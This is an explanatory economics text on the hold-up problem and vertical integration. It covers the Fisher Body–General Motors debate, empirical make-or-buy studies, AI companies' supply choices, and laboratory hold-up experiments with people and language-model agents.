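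The threat worked because GM's managers still knew little about making bodies. The brothers had kept Fisher apart from the rest of GM, and Sloan had let them because he hoped to win their loyalty. Executives also feared that the brothers would join a competitor and take many of Fisher's staff with them. This is a problem for Klein's argument that a firm secures the skills of a large team by buying the company that employs it. Six brothers could act together much more easily than thousands of employees, and GM believed that other staff would follow them.

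GM then tried to make itself less dependent. It released the options in three yearly instalments to give the brothers a reason to stay. It made the two eldest retire and took over Fisher's management, with the remaining four assisting.

Freeland describes GM as having to "pay yet again" for Fisher Body. Klein calls this a gross overstatement. An option to buy at $40 is valuable only because the price may rise. If GM's shares had reached $50, the brothers would have made $1 million. Klein estimates that the options were worth about $1.1 million when GM agreed to them. By his figures, the brothers had received about $65 million in 1926, over $36 million more than their share of Fisher's net assets.

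Klein also doubts that this was a hold-up. The brothers had no employment contract to break, and after selling their shares they needed a new incentive to work hard. Companies often adjust executives' options for the same reason when share prices fall. He accepts that a hold-up does not require a broken contract, and that the brothers may have exploited GM's investment in a business that only they could run. But he argues that anyone who uses a definition this broad must also apply it to Flint.

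Klein is right to ask for the same definition of a hold-up in both cases, but the evidence is better for 1934 than for 1925. In a letter written at the time, a participant in the 1934 events reported an ultimatum and called it almost a hold-up. The evidence for 1925 is a refusal to build, which Sloan explained decades later.

Freeland's claim that the merger made GM more vulnerable is harder to establish. The brothers had also nearly left in 1924, before the merger, and had won a new pay deal. GM was vulnerable both times because it relied on a few people, and the merger did not change that. The merger may have increased the risk if, as Freeland says, independent body makers had almost disappeared by 1934. But Ford was still buying most of its bodies from such firms, so GM probably had some alternative, though perhaps not a good one.

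### How Klein's account changed

Klein maintained for thirty years that Fisher had held up GM, but he changed his mind about when and how:

| Klein's account | When | What Fisher did | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | By 1924 | Charged too much and would not build near GM | Nearly all its new plants were near GM |
| 1988–1998 | By 1924 | Also used too much labour | Nobody has found evidence of this |
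| 2000 | 1925–26 | Refused to build in Flint | Fisher had other reasons to stay in Detroit |
| 2007 | 1922 | Got GM to pay for half the new plants | The contract did not say who should pay |

The last version came after Klein obtained a copy of the 1919 contract. In 1922 GM wanted small body plants beside Chevrolet's factories, instead of bodies shipped from Detroit or Cleveland. Fisher opened six by 1924. It paid for three, and GM paid for the other three and leased them to Fisher. Klein (2007) argues in *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* that this arrangement was the hold-up. On his reading, the companies had originally understood that Fisher would pay for its own plants, and the 17.6 per cent margin was meant to give it a return on that capital. GM took over part of the capital cost but kept paying the full margin.

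Suppose that a plant costs $1 million and that the bodies made there cost $1 million a year in labour and materials. Fisher's margin is $176,000 a year, which is a 17.6 per cent return on the plant if Fisher paid for it. If GM pays for the plant instead, Fisher keeps the margin less whatever rent GM charges. At a rent of $60,000 a year, Fisher keeps $116,000 without having invested in the building.

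Wright (2007), in *Klein v. Coase III*, explains that this version fits the evidence on locations because Fisher only threatened to put plants in the wrong places, and GM gave way. Companies that bargain sensibly will build where costs are lowest and argue only over who pays, so a hold-up can succeed without any plants being misplaced. Wright, Klein's former doctoral student and research assistant, sees the change as a correction of details based on new documents.

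The argument is sound, but it makes the claim much harder to check, because a friendly agreement to share the cost would have produced the same six plants. The claim then depends on what the companies had understood in 1919. Brooks points out that the contract did not mention where Fisher should build or who should pay, and that Klein himself says nobody had foreseen GM's request. If so, it is unclear how Fisher could have had a duty to pay for all six. At the 1922 meeting where Fred Fisher suggested leasing plants on Chevrolet's land, those present also agreed that Fisher Body should not issue more senior securities. This suggests that its finances were one reason for the arrangement.

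The contract also let GM buy bodies elsewhere if Fisher failed to fill its orders, and in serious cases build or buy its own plants. These rights would have been worth less in practice because GM did not know how to make closed bodies.

Klein also used the same facts to support two conflicting claims. In 2000 he cited plants that GM had financed, including ones for Chevrolet in St. Louis and Tarrytown, when describing the years in which the contract worked well. In 2007 he treated GM's financing of such plants as the hold-up itself.

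Brooks finds a similar difficulty in another of Klein's examples. In 1902 a man named Henry agreed to pay £75 for rooms overlooking the coronation procession of Edward VII. The king fell ill, and the organisers postponed the procession. Klein argued that the owner, Krell, violated the obvious intent of their agreement, and so held up Henry, by not moving the booking to the new date. The English Court of Appeal thought the two men had never considered a cancellation. If so, they had no shared understanding for Krell to violate, which makes it hard to identify a hold-up.

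### Whether the contract bound GM at all

The contract allowed Fisher to accept GM's orders "in whole or in part". Goldberg argued from such terms that a court would not have enforced the contract, and he thought GM's lawyers must have known this. If they did, GM could have bought its bodies elsewhere whenever it liked, and Fisher had much less power over it.

Klein replies that both companies treated the contract as binding. That is reasonable, because a company that believes it cannot leave a contract will bargain as if it cannot. Sloan testified that GM was "bound by a contract", which is better evidence of what GM's managers believed than an inference about what its lawyers must have known.

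### A model of the switch to ownership

Klein could not fully explain why a surge in demand should have led Fisher to hold up GM. *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) offers an explanation that does not depend on reputation. Its model adds supply contracts to the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore. Either company can pay to improve a body plant, and the plant is equally useful whichever pays. As in the original theory, the only danger is that the companies invest too little beforehand.

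In an invented example, one more unit of improvement saves Fisher 6 in costs under the exclusive contract and is worth 2 to GM in better bodies. If the companies stopped cooperating, the improvement would also be worth 1 to Fisher in work for other customers if Fisher owned the plant, or 3 to GM if GM owned it. If they cooperate fully, the improvement is worth 15 in total. Each company receives what it would get without a new deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

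If the firms stayed separate with an exclusive contract, Fisher would get 7 and GM would get 2 without a new deal. A new deal would add 6, and Fisher's half would bring its return to 10. If the firms merged and had no supply contract, GM would get 3 and Fisher nothing without a new deal. A new deal would add 12, and GM's half would bring its return to 9. Keeping the firms separate and letting Fisher invest is therefore better.

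Now suppose that demand surges. The improvement is worth 5 to GM under the contract instead of 2, and control of the improved plant is worth 6 to GM instead of 3:

| Return on one more unit of improvement | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| To Fisher, as a separate firm with an exclusive contract | 10 | 10 |
| To GM, after a merger | 9 | 12 |
| To both together | 15 | 18 |

GM now has the stronger reason to invest, so a merger is better. This matches what happened, since GM announced the Flint plant as soon as it owned all of Fisher. In the model, nobody behaves badly or breaks an understanding.

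Roider says that the surge weakened Fisher's incentive to invest, but the model's equations do not imply this. Fisher's return is 10 before and after the surge, and falls only as a share of the total. The model can thus explain why the companies changed who owned the plants, but not why Fisher would refuse an investment in 1925 that it would have made in 1923. Roider also chose assumptions to fit the case, including that control mattered more to GM than to Fisher, and left out the brothers' skills. The result shows that Klein's emphasis on demand is consistent with the property-rights theory, but it is not further evidence of what happened.

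### How economists came to accept the story

Coase recalled in *The Conduct of Economics* (2006) that the case attracted little interest for the first ten years. That changed after he discussed it in lectures at Yale in 1987 and Klein replied in print. Brooks observes that Coase, the story's greatest critic, did much to spread it.

Coase called the Flint quarrel "a normal business dispute" and asked why so many able economists had chosen "error rather than truth". He answered that economists who trust their theory to predict how people would behave see little need to find out what people did. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) adds that Coase found Klein's response to the critics shamefully inadequate.

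One small mistake supports Coase's complaint. The 1978 article described the new closed bodies as largely metal, and in 1996 two other economists wrote, in a summary Coase quotes as typical, that the contract was for metal bodies. But the bodies had wooden frames, as anyone who looked into how Fisher made them would have learned.

Wright quotes Klein's retort that Coase's own 1937 article was "essentially pure theory". Wright thinks the quarrel did some good, because it sent Klein back to the archives and because a close study of one contract can suggest ideas to test on many firms.

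### What one case can settle

The documents rule out the best-known version of the story, in which Fisher scattered its plants to increase transport charges. They also establish that the two companies quarreled over Flint. But they cannot show what each company expected of the other in 1919, which we would need to know to distinguish a hold-up from hard bargaining over a gap in a contract. Letters from the Flint negotiations might help, especially if they recorded what Fisher asked for in return for building there. Accounts showing what Fisher earned on GM's work alone might also help.

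Even a complete record of the Fisher case would not settle the wider argument, because Coase and Klein disagree about how firms in general behave. One case cannot show whether hold-up rarely leads firms to integrate, as Coase claims, or whether integration becomes more likely as specific investments grow, as Klein claims. For this reason Brooks considers the continuing debate over Fisher pointless as a test of the theory.

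Another problem is how economists selected the case. Klein and his colleagues chose Fisher Body as an illustration, and in that case the firms merged. Coase chose A. O. Smith, whose long partnership with GM points the other way. To find out which is more typical, economists would have to compare many supply relationships, including those where the buyer made large specific investments but never bought its supplier.

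## How often dependence leads to integration

In *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, one of the first studies to compare many purchases, Monteverde and Teece (1982) examined 133 car components used by GM and Ford. They classed a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80 per cent of what it needed. An engineer rated how much design effort each component took. The companies were more likely to make the components that took the most effort and those that only one company used.

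Monteverde and Teece used design effort as a proxy for know-how. A supplier that helps to develop a new part learns things about it that no rival knows, so switching suppliers later is expensive. They concluded that GM and Ford brought design and production in-house where this knowledge would otherwise have given a supplier power over the carmakers. Although a firm cannot own its engineers, it can make sure that its own staff acquire the knowledge instead of another firm's.

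In 1984 Scott Masten published a similar study of 1,887 components for a large aerospace system. The contractor had recorded whether each component was complex and whether other customers could use it. Masten estimated how likely the contractor was to make each type itself:

| | Complex | Simple |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only to this contractor | 92% | 2% |
| Useful to others too | 31% | under 1% |

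A contractor can describe a simple part fully in a contract, so it hardly matters that nobody else wants the part. Specialised design makes the contractor much more likely to produce a part itself only when the part is also complex, as the theory predicts.

Ordinary production costs matter as well. Also in 1984, Gordon Walker and David Weber examined 60 make-or-buy decisions at one division of an American car maker. The best predictor of the division's choice was whether an outside supplier could make the part more cheaply. The division was slightly more likely to make a part itself when it was uncertain how many it would need.

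### Coal contracts and regional airlines

Some power plants are right next to the coal mine that supplies them, like the glass company's plant beside the bottler. Paul Joskow found in 1985 that the plant and mine were more likely to have the same owner at these sites. But many utilities signed very long contracts instead.

Joskow's *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987) then examined 277 coal contracts to see what determined their length. The two sides signed longer contracts when they had more specific investment to protect. Contracts for power plants beside a mine ran more than ten years longer than otherwise similar ones. Contracts were also longer for large annual quantities, which are harder to replace at short notice, and for coal from the western states, where quality varies more and a plant has fewer ways to get coal from elsewhere.

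These results support the idea that businesses protect specific investments, but they support Coase as much as Klein on how businesses do it. Kosnik and Lange (2009) report that American power plants bought most of their coal under long-term contracts and only about 15 per cent on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery. The average contract shortened from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to bring coal from far away, so plants depended less on any one mine. That would explain the change, though falling coal prices also gave buyers a reason to avoid long commitments.

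Airlines show a different reason to own a supplier. Large American carriers pay regional airlines to fly some of their shorter routes, and own only some of these partners. Forbes and Lederman (2009), in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, compared routes between pairs of cities and found that the large carriers were more likely to use a regional airline they owned on routes where bad weather often disrupted flights and on routes that fed many of their other flights.

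Suppose a snowstorm halves the number of planes that can land at a hub. The large carrier wants to cancel the short flights with the fewest connecting passengers, whichever airline operates them. An independent partner may want to protect its own schedule and payments, and there is no time to negotiate. If the carrier owns the partner, it can decide which flights to cancel. But ownership can raise labor costs, because independent regional airlines usually pay lower wages and their staff may demand the parent company's pay after a takeover.

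Most studies of integration examine only who owns what, not whether ownership helped. In a second article, published in 2010, Forbes and Lederman compared carriers' delays and cancellations at the same airport on the same day. Carriers that owned their regional partner there did better, and their advantage grew in bad weather. But a regional airline can fly its planes for another carrier, so the aircraft are not very specific to one relationship. The benefit seems to come more from quick adjustment, as in the Boeing case, than from preventing a partner from taking quasi-rents.

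### Counting the results

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) collects statistical studies, mostly from economics journals, and lists 25 tests of whether specific investments make integration more likely. A result is significant here if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Kind of specific investment | Tests | Significantly more integration | Significantly less integration |
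|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Human | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Dedicated capacity | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Site | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| General | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 1 |

Five of the other six results also point in the predicted direction. The exception, under human assets, is Christopher Woodruff's finding that shoe makers in Mexico were less likely to own shops if fashions changed often. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence "overwhelming". Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman, who surveyed hundreds of articles from several disciplines in 2008, also found considerable support for the theory.

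David and Han (2004) found less support for the theory in *A systematic assessment of the empirical support for transaction cost economics*. Of the 308 statistical tests they examined from 63 articles, a little under half supported it. Support was above average for predictions about specific investments, but weak for predictions about uncertainty and for the claim that firms perform better when they organise purchases as the theory recommends. David and Han also found that researchers disagreed considerably about how to measure the theory's main concepts.

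The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. David and Han examined more of the theory's claims, and they counted tests that found no clear effect as evidence against the theory, although a small study can easily miss a real effect. If the theory were false, chance would produce a significant result in the predicted direction about once in 40 tests, or roughly eight times in 308. The actual number was many times that. Journals may prefer to publish positive results, which would inflate both counts, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

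Neither count measures how often a dependent buyer ends up owning its supplier. A statistically significant result means only that integration is more common with specific investments than without them, whether the increase is from 5 per cent of purchases to 10 or from 30 to 90. Masten's estimates are unusually helpful because they give the probabilities of integration, but they describe only one contractor.

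### Why the correlation may mislead

Firms choose how specific their investments are, and this choice may depend on who owns the supplier. A car maker that already owns a parts factory can safely fill it with machines that are useless to anyone else. An independent supplier would buy more flexible machines because it fears hold-up. Specific investments and ownership would then appear together even if such investments had never led a firm to buy a supplier.

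Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, studied the American Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990, which made power plants cut their sulphur emissions and imposed the first limits on the dirtiest plants. Plants that had relied on one kind of coal had to consider others, so they became less tied to their old suppliers. Kacker compared changes in coal purchasing at the plants most affected with changes at other plants over the same period, which removes much of the influence of general trends such as falling coal prices. Kacker found wide support for the prediction that less specific investment leads to weaker commitments. Because the change was imposed from outside, this is better evidence of cause than a simple correlation, although it concerns contracts and not ownership.

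Specialisation is also hard to measure. Public data seldom record how specialised a machine or a skill is, so researchers often ask managers to rate it. A manager may rate a part as more specialised because the firm makes it itself. Other measures capture several things at once. Lafontaine and Slade list the engineering result from GM and Ford as evidence about both human assets and complexity, because a part that takes more design effort may involve more know-how or may just be harder to describe in a contract.

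Even a perfect measure of dependence would not rule out other explanations for integration. A supplier that makes a part for only one customer cannot spread its costs over other customers, so the customer loses little by making the part itself. Williamson's theory includes this reason for integrating, which does not require anyone to behave opportunistically. A company may also make the parts that are hardest to design because its engineers are better at designing them than any supplier's. Carter and Hodgson (2006), in *The impact of empirical tests of transaction cost economics*, re-examined the most prominent studies with rival explanations in mind, because evidence that fits several theories cannot settle which is right.

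Property-rights theory sometimes predicts the opposite of Williamson's theory, as Michael Whinston pointed out in 2003. In the earlier example of two parties who share a machine, suppose the buyer's investment creates a value of 20√*i* and the supplier's creates 8√*j*. The buyer should own the machine because its investment matters more. If the supplier's investment becomes three times as productive, creating 24√*j*, the two have more to lose by parting, so on Williamson's account the buyer has a stronger reason to own the machine. But the net surplus is now 201.75 if the buyer owns it and 210 if the supplier does. The supplier should own it, because its investment is now the more important one to encourage.

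The two theories therefore disagree when a supplier's investment becomes more valuable. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2005 that British manufacturers were more likely to own suppliers when their own industry was research-intensive, and less likely when the supplier's was. Both results fit property-rights theory, as do Woodruff's shoe shops, because a shopkeeper's judgement about what will sell is worth more when fashions change quickly. But Lafontaine and Slade find such results rare among manufacturers and their suppliers, where most of the evidence favours Williamson when the two theories differ.

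More specific investment could also make separate ownership work better. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* considers suppliers who can invest in more than one thing, including their own outside options. A supplier whose equipment is useless elsewhere has no reason to seek other customers just to improve its bargaining position, so it avoids the kind of wasteful spending that Hart and Moore described.

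### Owning plants without using their output

If firms buy suppliers to secure an input, those suppliers should mostly supply their owners. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, tested this for American firms that owned plants at successive stages of production. They identified these chains of plants from censuses taken between 1977 and 1997, and used surveys from 1993 and 1997 to trace shipments. About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their own firm's downstream plants.

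Atalay and colleagues argue that firms own chains of production to share intangible inputs, such as good management. A company that runs one factory well may do the same for a factory that makes a related product, even if neither factory supplies the other. In support of this, they found that plants that changed owner began to resemble the acquiring firm's other plants in what they made and where they shipped it. Similarly, the median foreign affiliate of an American multinational ships nothing to its parent.

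This weakens any argument that infers the importance of hold-up from the amount of integration in the economy. A steel company that owns an iron foundry may never have worried about the foundry's prices. The studies of cars and aircraft are less affected, because they start with parts a company needs and examine whether it makes them. Some owned plants may also serve as insurance, as in tapered integration, but that explanation is less plausible if the plant never ships anything to its owner in normal times.

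Ownership does affect where firms send their goods. A follow-up paper, *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (Atalay, Hortacsu and colleagues, 2017), examined shipments from tens of thousands of plants and distributors. If a firm owned one more suitable customer in an area, its shipments there rose by as much as if the area had been 40 per cent closer. Firms evidently find it easier to trade internally, whatever the reason.

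### Windsurf loses access to Claude

AI companies now face make-or-buy decisions for the agents they run. A company that fears hold-up should worry most about inputs it cannot easily replace. A company facing a shortage will buy from anyone who has capacity while it builds its own. A company that wants to avoid paying the supplier's margin will start making the input once it uses enough for the savings to cover the fixed cost, even if the supplier has kept every promise.

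Windsurf made a coding tool that used AI models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

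The short notice put Windsurf in a position like that of the newspaper whose press owner threatens to stop printing. Windsurf had built its product partly around Claude, and some customers had chosen it for that reason. But Anthropic declined to sell rather than asking for a higher price, so this was not hold-up.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons at a TechCrunch event that week. Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for long-term customers, and "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The second reason seems to have mattered more. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July, and the start-up Cognition bought what remained of the company and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably had not ended in those six weeks, but it no longer faced the prospect of supplying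 OpenAI. In August, Wired reported that Anthropic had also withdrawn OpenAI's own access to Claude, citing a breach of its terms.

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies competitors access to a supplier or to customers. Lafontaine and Slade report that half of the studies of concentrated markets, where researchers expect to find foreclosure, show no sign of it. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it had a possible reason to weaken Windsurf, but it kept supplying other competing tools.

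Windsurf lost a good part of its supply from one model developer because it had agreed to integrate with another, much as Fisher Body lost its other customers once GM owned it. The damage was limited because Windsurf could offer Google's models immediately and buy some Claude capacity through other companies. A firm that depended on a single model with no substitute would have fared much worse.

### Coding tools that train their own models

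Windsurf released its own family of models, SWE-1, in May 2025, a few weeks before it lost access to Claude. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, followed in October with a model called Composer. Both companies kept offering outside models, so their integration was tapered.

Anysphere emphasised speed as a reason for building its own model, Composer. It said programmers want the most capable model that still answers quickly enough for them to keep working, and that Composer was about four times as fast as models of similar ability. A tool maker can also train a model on the exact tasks its customers perform, which a general supplier has less reason to do.

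The suppliers' prices gave them another reason. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that Windsurf's gross margins had been strongly negative, meaning it cost more to serve customers than they paid. Model fees were a large part of the cost. Suppose a company in this position pays $12 a month per customer in model fees and could run its own model for $5. It would save $84 a year per customer. If developing the model cost $42 million a year, training its own would break even at 500,000 customers.

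Company growth is enough to make this calculation favour self-supply, even if nobody makes a threat. Hold-up would lower the number of customers needed. If the supplier raised its fee to $19 once the company depended on it, 250,000 customers would be enough to justify self-supply.

Fear of hold-up probably contributed to coding-tool makers' decisions to train their own models. By 2025 the main model developers were all selling coding tools, so tool makers were buying their most important input from competitors. Windsurf's experience had shown how quickly a developer could cut off access. But Windsurf trained its first model before it lost access, and several developers were competing to supply such companies. The suppliers' margin and the need for speed explain the timing at least as well as fear of hold-up does.

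### Chips and data centres

Shortage is the clearest motive for integration further up the supply chain. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run most AI models, and had to release its new model GPT-4.5 in stages. Elon Musk's company xAI built its own data centre in Memphis after hearing that the work would take 24 months, and says it finished in 122 days. Both companies looked for more capacity because they could not get enough soon enough at the going price, not because the price had risen.

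OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft looks more like the textbook case. Microsoft had been its exclusive supplier of cloud computing since 2019, and demand then grew far beyond what either had planned for. GM and Fisher Body merged in roughly these circumstances. OpenAI and Microsoft instead loosened their contract in January 2025, leaving Microsoft only the right to match other offers for new capacity. OpenAI then signed large agreements with other providers. In October, Microsoft gave up its right to match offers, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Each needed the other's future business and could offer something the other wanted.

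The margin is easier to see with chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs for AI, reported a gross margin of about 75 per cent for the year to January 2025, meaning that it spent about $25 on producing and delivering the goods for every $100 of sales. A very large customer could save a lot by designing its own chip, although it would have to pay for the design and would still pay a margin to the firms that help develop and manufacture it.

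In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced plans for computing equipment built around chips that OpenAI designs. The equipment would draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. OpenAI said that designing its own chips would let it build what it had learned from its models into the hardware. OpenAI has integrated only into design. It still relies on Broadcom to develop the chips and on an outside factory to make them, and the custom design is a new specific investment that it must protect.

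Switching away from Nvidia is hard for its customers because they have written much of their software for its chips, and changing it takes time and skilled people. Nvidia could use this to hold them up, but its prices were already high for customers who had bought nothing before, which suggests that the high prices come from scarcity and market power. Customers have also reduced their dependence without making their own chips. Anthropic, for example, said in October 2025 that it used chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and that it would expand its use of Google's to as many as a million.

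OpenAI's agreement with another chip maker, AMD, includes something close to a hostage. OpenAI agreed to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. OpenAI receives these rights in stages, as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. If it stopped buying chips, it would lose the rights it had not yet earned. AMD can therefore invest in preparing for OpenAI's orders with less fear that OpenAI will threaten to leave unless AMD lowers its price.

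Suppliers of data centres may be more exposed than the AI companies that use them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York, which Fluidstack would build to suit Anthropic's work. The owner of a building full of AI chips cannot move it, and could find other tenants while computing is scarce but far fewer if demand falls. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that Microsoft provided 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. It protected itself with multi-year contracts that require customers to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Coal mines have long used similar terms with power plants.

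## What people and language models do in hold-up experiments

Company records rarely show what each side expected before one of them invested, which is why economists still argue about Fisher Body. Laboratory experiments involve small sums and often use students as participants, but the experimenter sets the cost and value of each investment, so researchers know both how much a partner could take and how much the partner does take.

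### Promises and threats

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson paired students at the Stockholm School of Economics who sat in different rooms and never learned each other's names. One student in each pair, the seller, could spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100 kronor. The other, the buyer, then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller refused, both got nothing and the seller still lost the 60.

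If both cared only about money, the buyer would offer almost nothing, so the seller would not invest. But 14 of 40 sellers invested. The most common offer was 80 kronor, which repays the seller's investment of 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. Other buyers offered much less, and three sellers turned down the lowest offers even though refusing cost them money.

In two other versions, either the seller or the buyer could send a written message:

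| Who could send a message | Sellers who invested | Average offer | Investor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 of 40 (35%) | 49 | –13 |
| Seller | 21 of 33 (64%) | 63 | –6 |
| Buyer | 16 of 30 (53%) | 70 | +9 |

The rise from 35 to 53 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 64 per cent probably is not. On average, investing paid off only when the buyer could write. Ten of those investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and all ten buyers kept their promises.

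Threats worked less well. Nine sellers who invested threatened to refuse anything below a certain amount. Five of their buyers offered less anyway, and four of the five sellers accepted. One accepted 30 kronor after threatening to refuse anything under 80.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by assuming that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. Suppose a seller has threatened to refuse less than 80 kronor and the buyer offers 50. If the seller accepts, the seller loses 10 and the buyer gains 50, a gap of 60. If the seller refuses, the seller loses 60 and the buyer gets nothing, so the gap is still 60. Carrying out the threat would cost the seller 50 kronor without making the outcome fairer. But a buyer who promised 80 can be both fair and honest by paying it.

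A sense of fairness can also discourage investment. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* describes an experiment in which purely selfish partners would have had no hold-up problem, yet participants invested in fewer than half of cases. For example, a partner who thinks it fair to split the 100 kronor equally leaves a seller who spent 60 with a loss of 10.

Partners who both want to be fair may also fail to agree. In a companion experiment, *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004), each side bargained by stating a demand. When they could not send messages, few sellers invested, and the demands were often incompatible. When the two sides did agree, the split was usually fair.

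### What a contract leads people to expect

Hart and Moore's later theory holds that people judge a deal against what their contract led them to hope for. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested this on students in Zurich. Each buyer chose between a rigid contract, which fixed the price, and a flexible one, which let the buyer pick the price later from a range. Sellers competed for the contracts in an auction that set the rigid contract's price or the bottom of the flexible contract's range.

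The seller's cost became known only after that. It was 20 four times out of five and 80 otherwise. The fixed price in a rigid contract never covered a cost of 80, so the two did not trade when the cost was that high. When they did trade, the seller could deliver low quality out of spite, which cost the seller 5 and the buyer 40. If sellers cared only about money, they would never do this, and buyers should always have chosen the flexible contract.

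When costs were low, buyers paid an average of 41 under rigid contracts and 51 under flexible ones. But sellers delivered normal quality 94 per cent of the time under rigid contracts and only 75 per cent under flexible ones. Even when failed trades are included, buyers earned more with rigid contracts, 78 against 69. A simple dislike of inequality cannot explain why sellers retaliated more under flexible contracts, because they were also paid more, but they knew that the buyer could have paid more still.

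Competition seems to have made low prices acceptable to sellers. When a computer drew the prices at random from earlier auction results, the share of normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 per cent. But no seller in this game made a specific investment, so it tests how people react to contracts, not whether contracts prevent hold-up.

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants. A seller could pay 8 euros to adapt a product to one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from 10 to 22 euros, a net gain of 4 euros for the pair. The product was worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer could see whether the seller had adapted the product, but the price in the contract could not depend on this.

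| Terms | After the seller's decision | Would a purely selfish seller invest? | Pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | No | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at 15 | No | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer may buy at 15, or decline and name another price | No | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |
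| Firm option | The buyer may buy at 15, or there is no sale | Yes | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |

A firm option gives the seller a reason to invest because the buyer will pay 15 for an adapted product worth 22 but not for an unadapted one worth 10. Adapting the product costs the seller 8, which leaves a profit of 7. With a fixed price, the seller receives 15 either way and earns more by not spending the 8. Fewer sellers invested with a fixed price than with no contract.

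In theory, the renegotiable option gives the seller no protection, because the buyer can decline it and offer 1. A seller who has already spent 8 loses 7 by accepting and 8 by refusing. Yet investment was much more common with this option than without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract price of 15 may have served as a reference point, which both sides came to see as the proper price. A general taste for fairness does not explain the increase, since the buyer is equally free to set the price in both cases.

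### The same game with AI agents

In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (October 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues had two large language models (LLMs), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, play this game. Each agent bought or sold for a named company, knew all the rules and payoffs, and had instructions to maximize the company's profit. The 96 scenarios came from 32 lines of business. In one, a vendor could adapt a seawater treatment unit to fittings in an aquarium's tank walls. Amounts were in thousands of dollars, and half the scenarios used three times the original amounts.

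Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to Sol. Each pairing played every scenario under the four sets of terms above and under a fifth, which had no contract but included 15 in the prompt as a commonly quoted price. That made 1,440 games.

Agents acting as sellers invested in all 288 games with a firm option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, the quoted price or the renegotiable option. With a fixed price, every buyer agent refused to sign because it expected to pay 15 for a product worth 10. By comparison, people invested 41.5 per cent of the time with no contract, 67.2 per cent with a renegotiable option and 90.9 per cent with a firm option.

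One Opus seller with a renegotiable option reasoned that the buyer would decline it and offer almost nothing. The seller concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." The buyer offered 1 for the unadapted unit, and the seller accepted.

When the seller does not adapt the unit, the two companies together lose 4, but the buyer is better off. It gets a plain unit worth 10 for almost no money, a gain of almost 10, whereas under the firm option it would pay 15 for a unit worth 22 and gain 7. The experimenters decided which contract was on offer. A buyer agent free to choose would have preferred no contract unless the seller paid it at least 3 in advance to accept a firm option, and the seller could afford to pay up to 7.

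### Why the sellers did not invest

Sellers never adapted a unit without a firm option, so the games could not show what buyers would have paid for a unit adapted without one. Yao and colleagues therefore told buyer agents that the seller had already done the work. No buyer offered more than $1,000 for the unit, which was worth $22,000, or $66,000 in the tripled scenarios. None used the renegotiable option to buy at the agreed price either, so the sellers had been right not to trust them.

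The agents may have behaved this way only because their prompts told them to maximize profit. To test this, the researchers removed that sentence and replayed the games with no contract and with each kind of option. Investment stayed at 0, 0 and 100 per cent respectively. However, the prompts still cast each agent as a company's sales or purchasing agent, and one of the two wordings still described the payoffs as profits. An instruction to treat the other company fairly would have been a stronger test.

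The researchers also tested whether the agents had recognised a textbook problem and remembered its answer. They ran 384 further games with new numbers, and in half of these the new prices reversed the usual answer. In one case the unit was worth 14 as it stood and 42 once adapted, adapting it cost less than 10, and the firm option price was 10. The buyer would pay 10 for the unadapted unit anyway, so the seller had no reason to adapt it. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted the unit, although a seller who had merely learned to invest whenever the option price covers the cost would have done so.

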